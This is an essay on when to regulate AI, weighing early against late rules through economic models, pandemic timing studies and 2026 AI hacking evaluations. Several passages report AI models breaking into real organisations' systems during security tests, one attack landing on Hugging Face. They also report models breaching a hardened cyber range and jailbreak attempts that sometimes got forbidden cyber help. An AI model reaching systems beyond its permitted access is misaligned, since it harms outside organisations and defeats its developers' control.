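The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws already cover from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Enforcement of some other provisions went ahead on 2 August 2026, as EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) reports. Those provisions include duties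 to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk deadline. By then, a company that had prepared on time had already paid most of its set-up costs, so the postponement saved it little more than running costs. It saved much more for a company that had put off preparing in the hope of a delay. Such late postponements reward companies for not preparing and may make them slower to prepare for the next deadline.

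Colorado's AI law had a similar history. Legislators passed it in 2024 with obligations that would take effect in 2026, and by 2025 proposals to repeal or delay it were already under discussion. In both places, some of the burden fell before the rules applied, so a calculation that starts when they take effect would leave it out.

The European delay does not show that the original date was too early. Employers already use software to rank applicants, so the crossing date for that use has passed. Postponing the rules spares companies 16 months of burden but exposes applicants to 16 more months of whatever harm the rules would have prevented. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on which is larger. The delay does show that legislators can move a start date after writing it into law, which is relevant to the claim that early rules are impossible to undo.

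### The entrenchment argument

On 22 October 2026, Cowen argued that AI could remain lightly regulated for now because later rules may be excessive. As EconoTimes reports, the post reflected a wider belief that much of the American economy becomes overregulated once rules arrive. "Overregulation will have decades, maybe centuries, to catch up and even the ledger," Cowen wrote. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

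1. Once American lawmakers regulate an industry, they tend to regulate it too heavily.
2. The excess lasts for decades or longer.
3. AI is likely to follow the same course.
4. Too little regulation now will therefore be balanced by too much later.

Cowen offered no data for the claim about overregulation, but some rules have lasted despite obvious drawbacks. *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* cites the National Environmental Policy Act, the American environmental review law that took effect in 1970. The article argues that the law's drawbacks were apparent almost from the beginning, yet serious attempts at reform are recent. Another example is the ban on Tesla selling cars directly to customers in 16 states, including Texas, where Tesla builds cars. Marginal Revolution attributes the ban to the political power of car dealers. On the pacing problem, Overcoming Bias, a blog on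 social science, adds that slow-moving governments greatly influence the markets they regulate, while markets influence governments less.

The last step of this argument is the weakest. An excessive rule in 2050 does not compensate someone harmed by an unregulated model in 2027, so the second error adds to the first rather than offsetting it. The entrenchment of rules is a reason to wait only if starting later would also delay or reduce the excessive regulation.

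If the burden grows over time, the best start date can be much later. Suppose the monthly burden is 1 for the first five years and 3 from then on, as requirements accumulate. Starting a month later delays the whole sequence by a month, so the planner should replace b in the timing rule with r × B, where r is the monthly discount rate and B is the present value of all the burdens from the start date on. At 5 percent a year, B is about 614, compared with 240 for a steady burden of 1, and r × B is about 2.6. The planner should then start when F(t) reaches 26 percent, in month 21 instead of month 13. If the burden rises to 12 after five years, which is more than the harm prevented, and nobody can ever repeal the measure, the start moves to month 142.

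The excess may not depend on when regulation starts, however. In Bernstein's theory, a scandal creates the regulator, as the thalidomide disaster helped create the modern Food and Drug Administration. If strict AI rules are most likely to follow a disaster, waiting for one could bring them sooner and make them harsher. A light measure that prevents the disaster would then reduce entrenchment. Unregulated practices can also become entrenched, which offsets some of the gain from waiting.

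The argument is also much stronger against some measures than others. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, shared the concern that premature rules constrain later choices. Ball opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, but supports SB 53, a later state law that relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Cowen also favours some early action. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Cowen wrote a column calling for a national and international effort to limit such incidents.

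Entrenchment matters most for bans. A post on Marginal Revolution about proposals to ban AI models from improving themselves asks what political process would ever lift the ban, and how companies could learn whether such models are safe if they couldn't build any. Anyone proposing a ban should be able to answer both questions before it starts.

### Expiry dates, reviews and size thresholds

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a set day unless legislators renew it. Inaction then ends the rule instead of preserving it, so opponents no longer need a majority to repeal it. In the example where the burden triples after five years, if a vote at that point had a 50 percent chance of preventing the increase, the effective burden would fall from 2.6 to 1.8, and the best start would move from month 21 to month 17. If legislators always renew the rule unchanged, the clause has no benefit.

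A drawback of putting an expiry date on an AI threshold is that the protection can end when people probably need it. A five-year measure that starts in month 13 expires in month 73, when the forecast gives an 81 percent chance that a model has already crossed the threshold. If legislators are deadlocked that month and can't renew the measure, it will lapse despite that risk.

Even if the planner is sure that no model has crossed by month 73, letting the measure lapse saves little. A crossing in the following months is still likely enough that the timing rule would bring the measure back in month 77. Unless the planner could reliably detect a crossing as it happened, four months of savings would hardly cover the cost of switching the measure off and on again. An expiry date therefore does little to avoid the cost of starting early, and is mainly useful for forcing legislators to revise a rule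 that has grown or missed its target.

A review clause carries less risk, because the measure stays in force while officials examine it. But if Bernstein was right, a review held years later, when the public has lost interest, lets the regulated companies strongly influence the result. Legislators can limit that influence by deciding in advance what evidence would justify relaxing the rule, and by having someone other than the responsible agency collect it. Large-scale revision is possible. McLaughlin cites Idaho, Virginia and British Columbia as places that have made deregulation work.

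Size thresholds reduce the harm to competition by exempting small companies. They work well when only large companies can build dangerous models, but less well as the cost of building them falls. Marginal Revolution observes that competitors can catch up faster than people had thought. An exemption that was harmless when the law passed could therefore later cover a company with a dangerous model. A legislature can avoid this by exempting small companies from paperwork while applying the main safeguard to any model with the dangerous ability, whoever built it.

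### The cost of unneeded warnings

People who have lived through a false alarm may pay less attention to the next warning. In a column on the Hugging Face incident, excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Cowen lists real problems that he says Americans overreacted to, including DDT, nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug. He quotes a commentator who feared a "full-blown AI takeover within months", and asks people who give such warnings to estimate what basic safeguards would cost and how much damage would remain despite them, preferably as a share of GDP.

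The list shows how hard it is to identify a false alarm afterwards. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, so the lack of serious failures may mean that the warnings worked. If an AI safeguard prevents every attack, it will be just as hard to tell whether the safeguard was needed.

Lifting a measure does not restore lost trust, and may draw attention to the mistake. Suppose the public decides that a measure was a false alarm if two years pass without a crossing, and that the resulting distrust does damage equal to 20 burden-months. If the measure starts in month 13, the chance of this happening is 49 percent, so the expected loss is almost 10 burden-months. Waiting reduces that chance only slowly, so accounting for distrust delays the best start by just one month, to month 14.

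How the planner explains the measure probably matters more than a month's delay. A measure that starts at the 10 percent quantile of the forecast will most likely look like a mistake if the planner announces it as a response to imminent danger. The planner can instead publish the forecast and describe the measure as insurance, so that the public knows to expect two quiet years.

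## What acting too late costs

Starting a measure late allows harm that it would have prevented, and some of that damage may be impossible to repair. During the delay, people may come to depend on the practice that the measure would restrict, and a disaster may push legislators into writing a harsh rule. Some of these problems grow faster than the delay, so the second month can be much worse than the first.

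The harm done before the measure starts, such as the break-ins in the network example, is the easiest part to count. Its size depends on how many people can use the model, how many of them want to attack someone, and how well defended their targets are. A month's delay therefore usually does much less harm while the model stays inside the company than after a public release.

### Published weights

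The clearest case of permanent harm is the publication of a dangerous model's weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publication ends these options permanently, because anyone can strip out the safeguards and run the model in private. (The institute is a British government body that tests AI models.)

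It also measured how far open-weight models trail private ones. On tests of individual hacking skills, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed like private models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

A planner must therefore forecast two crossing dates, one for private models and one for models that anyone can download. Vetting a private model's users is late if it starts after the first date, but a ban on publishing dangerous weights can still be in time if it takes effect before the second. If the gap holds, a skill that appears in a private model in November would reach a downloadable one between the following March and June. The institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether downloadable models will match the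 large jumps that private ones made in April 2026.

### Dependence and hurried rules

Open-weight models also show how an unregulated practice becomes entrenched. Companies can adapt them, run them cheaply without sending data to the provider, and rely on a version that nobody can change or discontinue. A company that has built its products on such a model has a reason to oppose later restrictions, even if it has no use for the model's hacking skills. Suppose every month without rules adds half a burden-month to the eventual burden of switching to them. The best time to start the measure in the 36-month example then moves from month 13 to month 10, because this added burden grows whether or not a model has crossed the threshold.

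Acting late can also produce a worse rule. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball recalls that the US government took radical control of the economy and daily life within weeks during the pandemic. He writes that government tends to "lash out aggressively" when it feels threatened. At the extreme, it could seize AI companies' computers and intellectual property under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry.

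Ball offers this as reassurance that officials would act in time, but it is also a reason to avoid a crisis. Suppose a timely measure has a burden of 1 a month, and a disaster would bring a one-in-four chance of a rule with a burden of 4 a month for five years. The expected extra burden after a disaster is then 45 burden-months, more than the total expected cost of the best plan in the 36-month example.

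### How delay multiplies harm

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* argues that the harm from acting too late multiplies because failures spread. If a fault in an AI model damages a water system that cools a data centre, for example, that one fault can cause several other failures. Each month's harm then adds to the base from which the next month's harm grows. The burden of an extra guardrail, by contrast, stays roughly the same each month.

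The argument comes from research on the pandemic. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, trace confirmed cases in the United Kingdom from 13 on 24 February 2020 to 677 on 9 March and 12,647 on 23 March. During the last two weeks, cases grew 18.7-fold. The doubling time is the number of days multiplied by log 2 and divided by the log of the growth factor, which gives 3.3 days. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies the number of cases by more than four. (Some of the growth may reflect wider testing.)

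If monthly harm doubles every D months, a delay of x months multiplies it by 2^(x/D). The table shows the total harm from a late start when harm begins at 1 unit a month.

| Months late | Harm stays steady | Harm doubles every 3 months | Harm doubles every 3 months up to 8 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 65 | 54 |
| 24 | 24 | 1,104 | 150 |

If harm keeps doubling every three months, the last three months of a two-year delay do about as much harm as the first 21 combined. A planner who judges the danger by the first few months would badly underestimate it, because steady and doubling harm look much the same early on.

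A measure may also fail to work if it comes too late. Malcai and Shur-Ofry argue that closing the border on 24 February could have curbed the British epidemic, but that by 23 March a few more infected travellers would have made little difference. They conclude that courts should sometimes accept strict measures when visible harm is small and question the same measures once harm is widespread. The usual legal instinct is instead to let restrictions grow with the damage.

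### Restrictions one or two weeks earlier

Epidemiologists tested the effect of delay in the United States by fitting a model to reported cases and deaths in 3,142 counties up to 3 May 2020. They then simulated the epidemic with the same restrictions imposed one or two weeks earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports a similar analysis for England up to 1 June. In the table, the actual outcome is set at 100.

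| | Two weeks earlier | One week earlier | Actual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cases | 11 | 44 | 100 |
| US deaths | 11 | 46 | 100 |
| New York area cases | 3 | 17 | 100 |
| England cases | 7 | 26 | 100 |

The second week of delay added more cases than the first: about 1.7 times as many in the United States, four times as many in England and six times as many around New York. Starting one week earlier would have prevented about 35,000 of the American deaths by 3 May, and starting two weeks earlier about 58,000.

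In England, starting a week sooner would also have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35, because there would have been fewer infections to bring down. The earlier start would have reduced the burden, so there was no trade-off of the kind the start-date formula assumes, in which starting earlier always increases the burden.

The American simulations also show why waiting for visible harm is dangerous. In the model, a new case takes about nine days to appear in the statistics, and a death takes 16. When restrictions were lifted in the simulations, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks although infections were already spreading faster. Waiting one more week to bring restrictions back added about 32,000 deaths by 1 July.

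Simulations of other countries had similar results. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites work by Dehning and colleagues on Germany in which moving social distancing by five days changed total cases at least threefold. But *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, which compared regions, found that timing usually changed the date of the peak by only about a day and had a strong effect only in regions that acted late. This does not contradict the simulations, because a peak can be much higher without changing date, but it does suggest that the effect of timing varied a lot between places.

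All these simulations assume that people would have obeyed the same rules a week or two earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. The American researchers acknowledge that this is idealised. The true benefit of acting earlier was probably smaller than estimated, but it would have to be very much smaller for delay to have done little harm.

### When delay does not multiply harm

Harm from AI may grow much more slowly than an epidemic, or not at all. A biased program for ranking job applicants does roughly the same damage each month if the number of employers using it is steady. If harm doubles every five years, a one-year delay allows 13 units of harm, compared with 12 if harm is steady. A limit on the number of victims also reduces the harm from delay. In the last column of the doubling table, which includes such a limit, a two-year delay allows 150 units of harm, compared with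 1,104 without the limit.

Cyberattacks fall between harms that multiply and harms that add up steadily. A stolen password can open one network after another, but a repair to a popular program protects everyone who installs it. How fast the harm grows therefore depends on whether attackers find weaknesses faster than defenders fix them. The costs of acting early don't always add up steadily either, since a restriction that stops an industry from learning can cause losses for decades. Before arguing for early action on the grounds that harm multiplies, a planner needs some evidence of how fast the harm would double, where it would level off, and whether the proposed measure would slow it.

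### How fast models passed the 2026 network tests

The AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

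The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

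| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about seven months after a model first beat the weak network. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to take much longer to beat Zero Energy. A test that takes five months to build gives planners little warning if models pass it much sooner than expected.

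The result does not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold in the network example, which involves live defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security team watching, that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the earlier Astra model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

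### Intrusions during tests, and attacks afterwards

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Anthropic reviewed its incidents and found that a faulty setup had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation.

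Some of the harm fell on outsiders. Hugging Face and other organisations suffered break-ins, and in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. But Martin reports that, as of 22 September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Because the break-ins happened during testing, a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have taken effect too late to prevent them.

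Evidence of wider harm came later in the autumn. On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. At that point, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of weaknesses being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are about slightly different things, but they suggest that attacks, like infections, can increase for weeks before officials are sure of it.

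The agency linked the rise to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to private ones. It also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. So far, the added harm seems to come from faster and cheaper versions of old attacks rather than from the skill that models displayed in Zero Energy. We would need counts from several dates to tell whether the "marked rise" means attacks are doubling or growing steadily.

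### Was there time to legislate?

Ball's 2024 essay opposed the California bill SB 1047 as premature. Evidence of real danger, Ball argued, would lead to a better law, probably a federal one, and there would be time to pass it. In Ball's view, anyone who thinks waiting would be too late has to believe three things together:

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million in damage.
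2. Nobody will control those models, because developers publish them, guard them badly or copy them into open-weight versions, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so later events offer a partial test.

Ball found the leap the most believable of the three, and the evidence for it is now fairly strong. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its successor solved it every time it finished. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. However, *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the generation of models that included Mythos and GPT-5.5 remained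 "on trend". Pass-or-fail tests can also make steady progress look sudden. The leap was quick, but the April results gave seven months' public warning of the November ones.

The record on control is mixed. Developers did not publish the weights of the strongest models, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one attempt in twelve still succeeded. The summer's intrusions came from companies' own tests, and attackers have used both resold access and open-weight models. Ball doubted that responsible companies would publish a model as dangerous as a private one already known to be capable of catastrophe. Ball may be right, but the narrowing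 gap leaves those companies only a few months to decide.

Ball was right that governments would not be indifferent. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the new state laws. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) covers the White House accord, which six companies are now carrying out.

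| Measure | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days | Binding |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits | Binding |
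| White House accord | September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors due by end of December 2026 | Internal safety teams, outside audits | Voluntary |

SB 53 was signed 12 months after the SB 1047 veto and took effect three months later, within Ball's 18 months. Illinois enacted its law three months after the April network test, although legislators had probably begun work on it earlier. The law takes effect eight or nine months after the test, and its audits start at least 20 months after the test. The White House accord came five months after the test.

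These dates also count against part of Ball's case. California and New York acted before the April results, without waiting for the kind of evidence Ball thought would produce a better law. When that evidence arrived, the federal government responded with a voluntary accord rather than a statute.

Acting too late doesn't require all three beliefs to be true either. Because of the pacing problem, a law can arrive after the harm even if officials are alarmed and models improve gradually. Some failure of control does seem necessary, since a perfectly guarded model would harm nobody.

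Even if all three beliefs were necessary, they could still justify acting early. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5 percent. That is enough to justify a measure that would then prevent ten times as much harm as the burden it imposes, because the threshold for such a measure is 10 percent.

When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in November 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Its publishing and reporting duties help officials learn about a dangerous model but do not restrict who may use it. OpenAI limited public use of Astra's hacking skills through its own safeguards, which it could introduce without waiting for a legislature.

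## What waiting for information is worth

The start-date formula assumes that a planner sets the date once, using today's forecast. Planners can sometimes do better by waiting to learn more before deciding. Whether waiting helps depends on how much harm occurs in the meantime and on whether the new information could change the decision.

Economists define the *value of information* as the amount by which a planner's expected cost falls when the planner learns something before choosing. Information that could not change the choice is worth nothing by this measure. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) explains that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the planner expects to learn, and that the information has value only because the planner is still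 free to act on it.

### An example with two periods

Suppose that a danger is real with probability 0.2 and that a rule against it costs 10 in each of two periods. If the danger is real, going without the rule costs 30 in the first period and 80 in the second. After the first period the planner learns the truth, whether or not the rule was in force. (This is a strong assumption, since people sometimes discover a danger only by using the technology, and tests can give wrong answers.)

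A planner who waits has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30, or 6, in the first period. If the danger turns out to be real, the planner adopts the rule for the second period, which adds an expected 0.2 × 10, or 2, for a total of 8. A planner who starts with a repealable rule loses 10 in the first period and keeps the rule only if the danger is real, which adds an expected 2, for a total of 12. If the rule is entrenched, so that nobody can repeal it, the planner loses 10 in each period, for a total of 20.

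The table also shows the costs if an uncovered first period costs 80 instead of 30, and if the truth never emerges.

| Plan | First-period loss of 30 | First-period loss of 80 | Loss of 30, no learning | Loss of 80, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 18 | 16 | 26 |
| Repealable early rule | 12 | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| Entrenched early rule | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting is the best plan at a first-period loss of 30, and it remains the best until the loss passes 50. At a loss of 80, the repealable rule is best, but waiting is still better than the entrenched rule and stays so until the loss passes 90.

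Learning reduces expected losses by 8 units both for the planner who waits and for the planner with a repealable rule, because each avoids an unnecessary second-period rule in the four cases out of five where the danger is not real. With or without learning, the expected loss from waiting is 4 units lower than from the repealable rule, because waiting leads to 6 units of expected harm in the first period while the rule imposes a burden of 10. The prospect of knowing more next year is therefore a good argument against an entrenched rule, but not against one that legislators can easily repeal.

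Most rules fall between these extremes. Suppose that, if the danger is not real, the attempt to repeal the rule fails with probability q. The early rule then costs 12 + 8q. With a first-period loss of 80, this is less than the cost of waiting if q is below 75 percent. With a loss of 60, waiting costs 14, so the early rule is better only if q is below 25 percent. Anyone who objects to a rule because it will be hard to remove should therefore have some estimate of the probability that repeal would fail.

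### The extra cost of an irreversible choice

The theory behind this example comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development of natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The government could delay the road and still build it later, but it could not get the forest back once the road was built.

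Planners often handle uncertainty by replacing each unknown benefit with its average. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Using the average leaves out the fact that a planner who has not taken an irreversible step, such as clearing a forest, can still respond to what happens later.

Fisher sets out the argument in two periods. Let B(0) be the second-period benefit if the land is still wild and B(1) the benefit if it is developed. Neither is known today. Developing now commits the planner to B(1). A planner who preserves the land and then learns both values can choose the larger one, for an expected benefit of E[max(B(0), B(1))]. A planner who ignores learning would expect only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

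E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)])

The option value is never negative, because choosing the better result in each case does at least as well as making one choice for all cases. In the example above, the entrenched rule is the irreversible development. A planner who waits and learns the truth expects to lose 2 in the second period, while one who waits and learns nothing loses 10, so the option value is 8.

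*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes this amount as a tax that corrects the mistake of ignoring future learning. If the first-period loss is 80, a planner who ignores future learning expects a loss of 26 from waiting and 20 from the entrenched rule, and so chooses the rule. A tax of 8 on the rule raises its total to 28, so the planner correctly waits.

The tax does not rule out irreversible choices. If the first-period loss is 100, waiting costs 22 even with learning, and the entrenched rule is better. Fisher and Hanemann corrected another economist who had confused the option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative even though option value never is. The same confusion can arise over AI, because waiting can have an option value without being the best choice.

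Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, argues for a similar rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). Under his rule, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth. With a first-period loss of 80, deferring the entrenched rule costs 6, not counting anything the planner learns. The information is worth 8, so the planner should wait.

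The option value can differ from what the information is worth to a planner who has not yet chosen a plan, a distinction Hanemann (1989) draws in *Information and the concept of option value*. Suppose the only choices are to wait or to adopt the entrenched rule, again with a first-period loss of 80. Learning lowers the cost of the best plan from 20 to 18, so this planner should pay at most 2 for the information, while a planner already committed to waiting should pay up to 8.

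### Harm can be irreversible too

The example assumes that a rule adopted in the second period works as well as an early one. That may be false if a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights during the first period. Suppose a second-period rule has no effect if no rule was in place in the first. With a first-period loss of 30, waiting now costs 6 in the first period and 16 in the second, or 22 in total. Both early rules cost less, even the entrenched one. Learning still saves 8 if the planner adopted a repealable rule early, but it saves nothing if the planner waited, because the planner can no longer act on the news.

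If r is the chance that waiting makes a real danger uncontrollable, the expected loss from waiting is 8 + 14r. An early rule is then better when 14r is larger than 4 + 8q, where q is the chance that the rule can't be repealed. This means r must be above 29 percent if the rule can certainly be repealed, and above 86 percent if it certainly can't. Choosing between acting early and waiting therefore requires estimates of both chances, not just the knowledge that the harm or the rule would be irreversible.

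Climate economists have studied the same conflict. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) explains that a country may regret emitting too much if it causes damage it cannot undo, which is a reason to emit less today. The country may also regret building expensive pollution controls if it learns that it did not need them, which is a reason to invest less in controls. A guide to cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, also notes that policy costs can be irreversible, for example when equipment has only one use.

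For AI, this makes set-up costs matter more than they did in the start-date formula, where they barely changed the date. Suppose adopting the rule requires a one-off payment of 5 for a monitoring system. A planner who adopts the rule early always pays it, while one who waits pays only if the danger is real. With this payment, the first-period loss at which the repealable rule becomes better than waiting rises from 50 to 70. Set-up costs therefore matter most when the planner expects to learn soon whether the measure is needed.

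Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a legal version of option value, a precautionary principle under which society pays a premium to preserve the status quo while it gathers information. He sees an implicit understanding of option value in the National Environmental Policy Act's emphasis on irreversible losses. But the Act has itself proved hard to change, so a rule that protects the option to preserve a forest can be difficult to revise later.

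A decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse such a ban, since it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. It probably wouldn't have replaced the state laws with a federal one soon, either.

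### When expected learning justifies more caution

Many decisions about risk are matters of degree, such as how much carbon to emit or how widely to release a model. In these decisions, expecting to learn more later is a reason to be more careful now only under certain conditions. The economist Larry Epstein worked out those conditions in 1980, and *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) restates his result.

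Epstein's test is based on how much one more unit of a risky activity today would add to future costs, assuming that people later respond as well as they can. This extra cost depends on how likely they then think the danger is. If a graph of the extra cost against that probability is convex (bowl-shaped), better information justifies less of the activity now. If it is concave (arch-shaped), better information justifies more. If it is neither, the effect of better information depends on the details.

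The shape matters because learning spreads beliefs out. A 20 percent chance today becomes 0 or 100 percent once the truth is known. On a bowl-shaped graph, the average height of the two ends, weighted by their probabilities, is greater than the height at 20 percent, so the activity looks more costly to someone who expects to learn.

In the two-period example, the activity is adopting an entrenched rule. Let p be the probability of danger in the second period. A planner who waited can choose the lower of two costs, 10 with the rule or an expected 80p without it. A planner with the entrenched rule bears a cost of 10 regardless. The extra cost of entrenchment is therefore 10 when p is zero, and it falls to zero once p reaches 12.5 percent. It is zero at today's probability of 20 percent, but a planner who will learn the truth has a 0.8 probability of finding that there is no danger, in which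 case the extra cost is 10. The expected extra cost is then 8, which is the option value again. A repealable rule has no extra cost at any probability, so learning does not affect the choice.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet Epstein's conditions, so we cannot use them to determine whether expecting better climate science is a reason to cut emissions sooner.

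Gollier and colleagues found a more specific condition for harms that accumulate. In their model, society consumes a possibly toxic product in two periods and learns about the damage in between. Learning has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period:

- Society will be able to manage the product better later, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back now.
- Its later consumption will depend on what it learns, which makes the future more uncertain and gives it a reason to be careful now.

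Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let v be the utility, or satisfaction, that people get from a given amount of consumption. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. For small risks, or when the damage can take only two values, learning justifies more caution now if P exceeds 2A. In a common family of utility functions, this requires relative risk aversion, which measures dislike of risks that are a given share of consumption, to be below 1.

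Economists disagree about how risk-averse people are. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high historical returns on shares would require a value of about 30. At that level, expecting to learn more would be a reason to consume more of the product now. In their simulation with a risk aversion of 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4. If society also cannot remove the toxic stock later, consumption falls below 2. With a risk aversion of 2, learning raises consumption when the stock is removable and can raise or lower consumption when the stock is not.

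Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that irreversibility favours caution more widely than this suggests. They say the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and attribute one important exception to people's reluctance to shift consumption between periods, not to their dislike of risk. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because if the condition fails, some kinds of new information would justify less caution, but the kind a planner actually expects might still justify more.

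A planner deciding on a single yes-or-no rule, with costs measured in money, can use Arrow and Fisher's result without knowing anything about prudence. When the choice is how much to do, the expectation of knowing more soon is a weak argument in either direction. Gollier and Treich likewise conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when the future is more uncertain has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh irreversibility.

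### Rinehart's case for holding the option

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option theory to argue against passing AI bills too soon. A real option is a firm's right, but not its obligation, to invest later. In Rinehart's view, regulators hold a similar option because they can act now or keep the power to act when they know more. The value of a new regulation includes its immediate net benefits and its effect on this flexibility. Rinehart concludes that when technology pulls further ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

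Rinehart assumes that some law would apply to AI in the meantime. More than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents already exist at the US federal level, and agencies have powers over consumer protection and product recalls. In the two-period example, existing law would reduce the first-period loss. If it halved that loss from 80 to 40, the cost of waiting would fall from 18 to 10, and waiting would cost less than the repealable rule. How much existing law reduces the loss depends on the harm. Courts already handle discrimination by hiring software, but a product recall cannot retrieve model weights once they are published.

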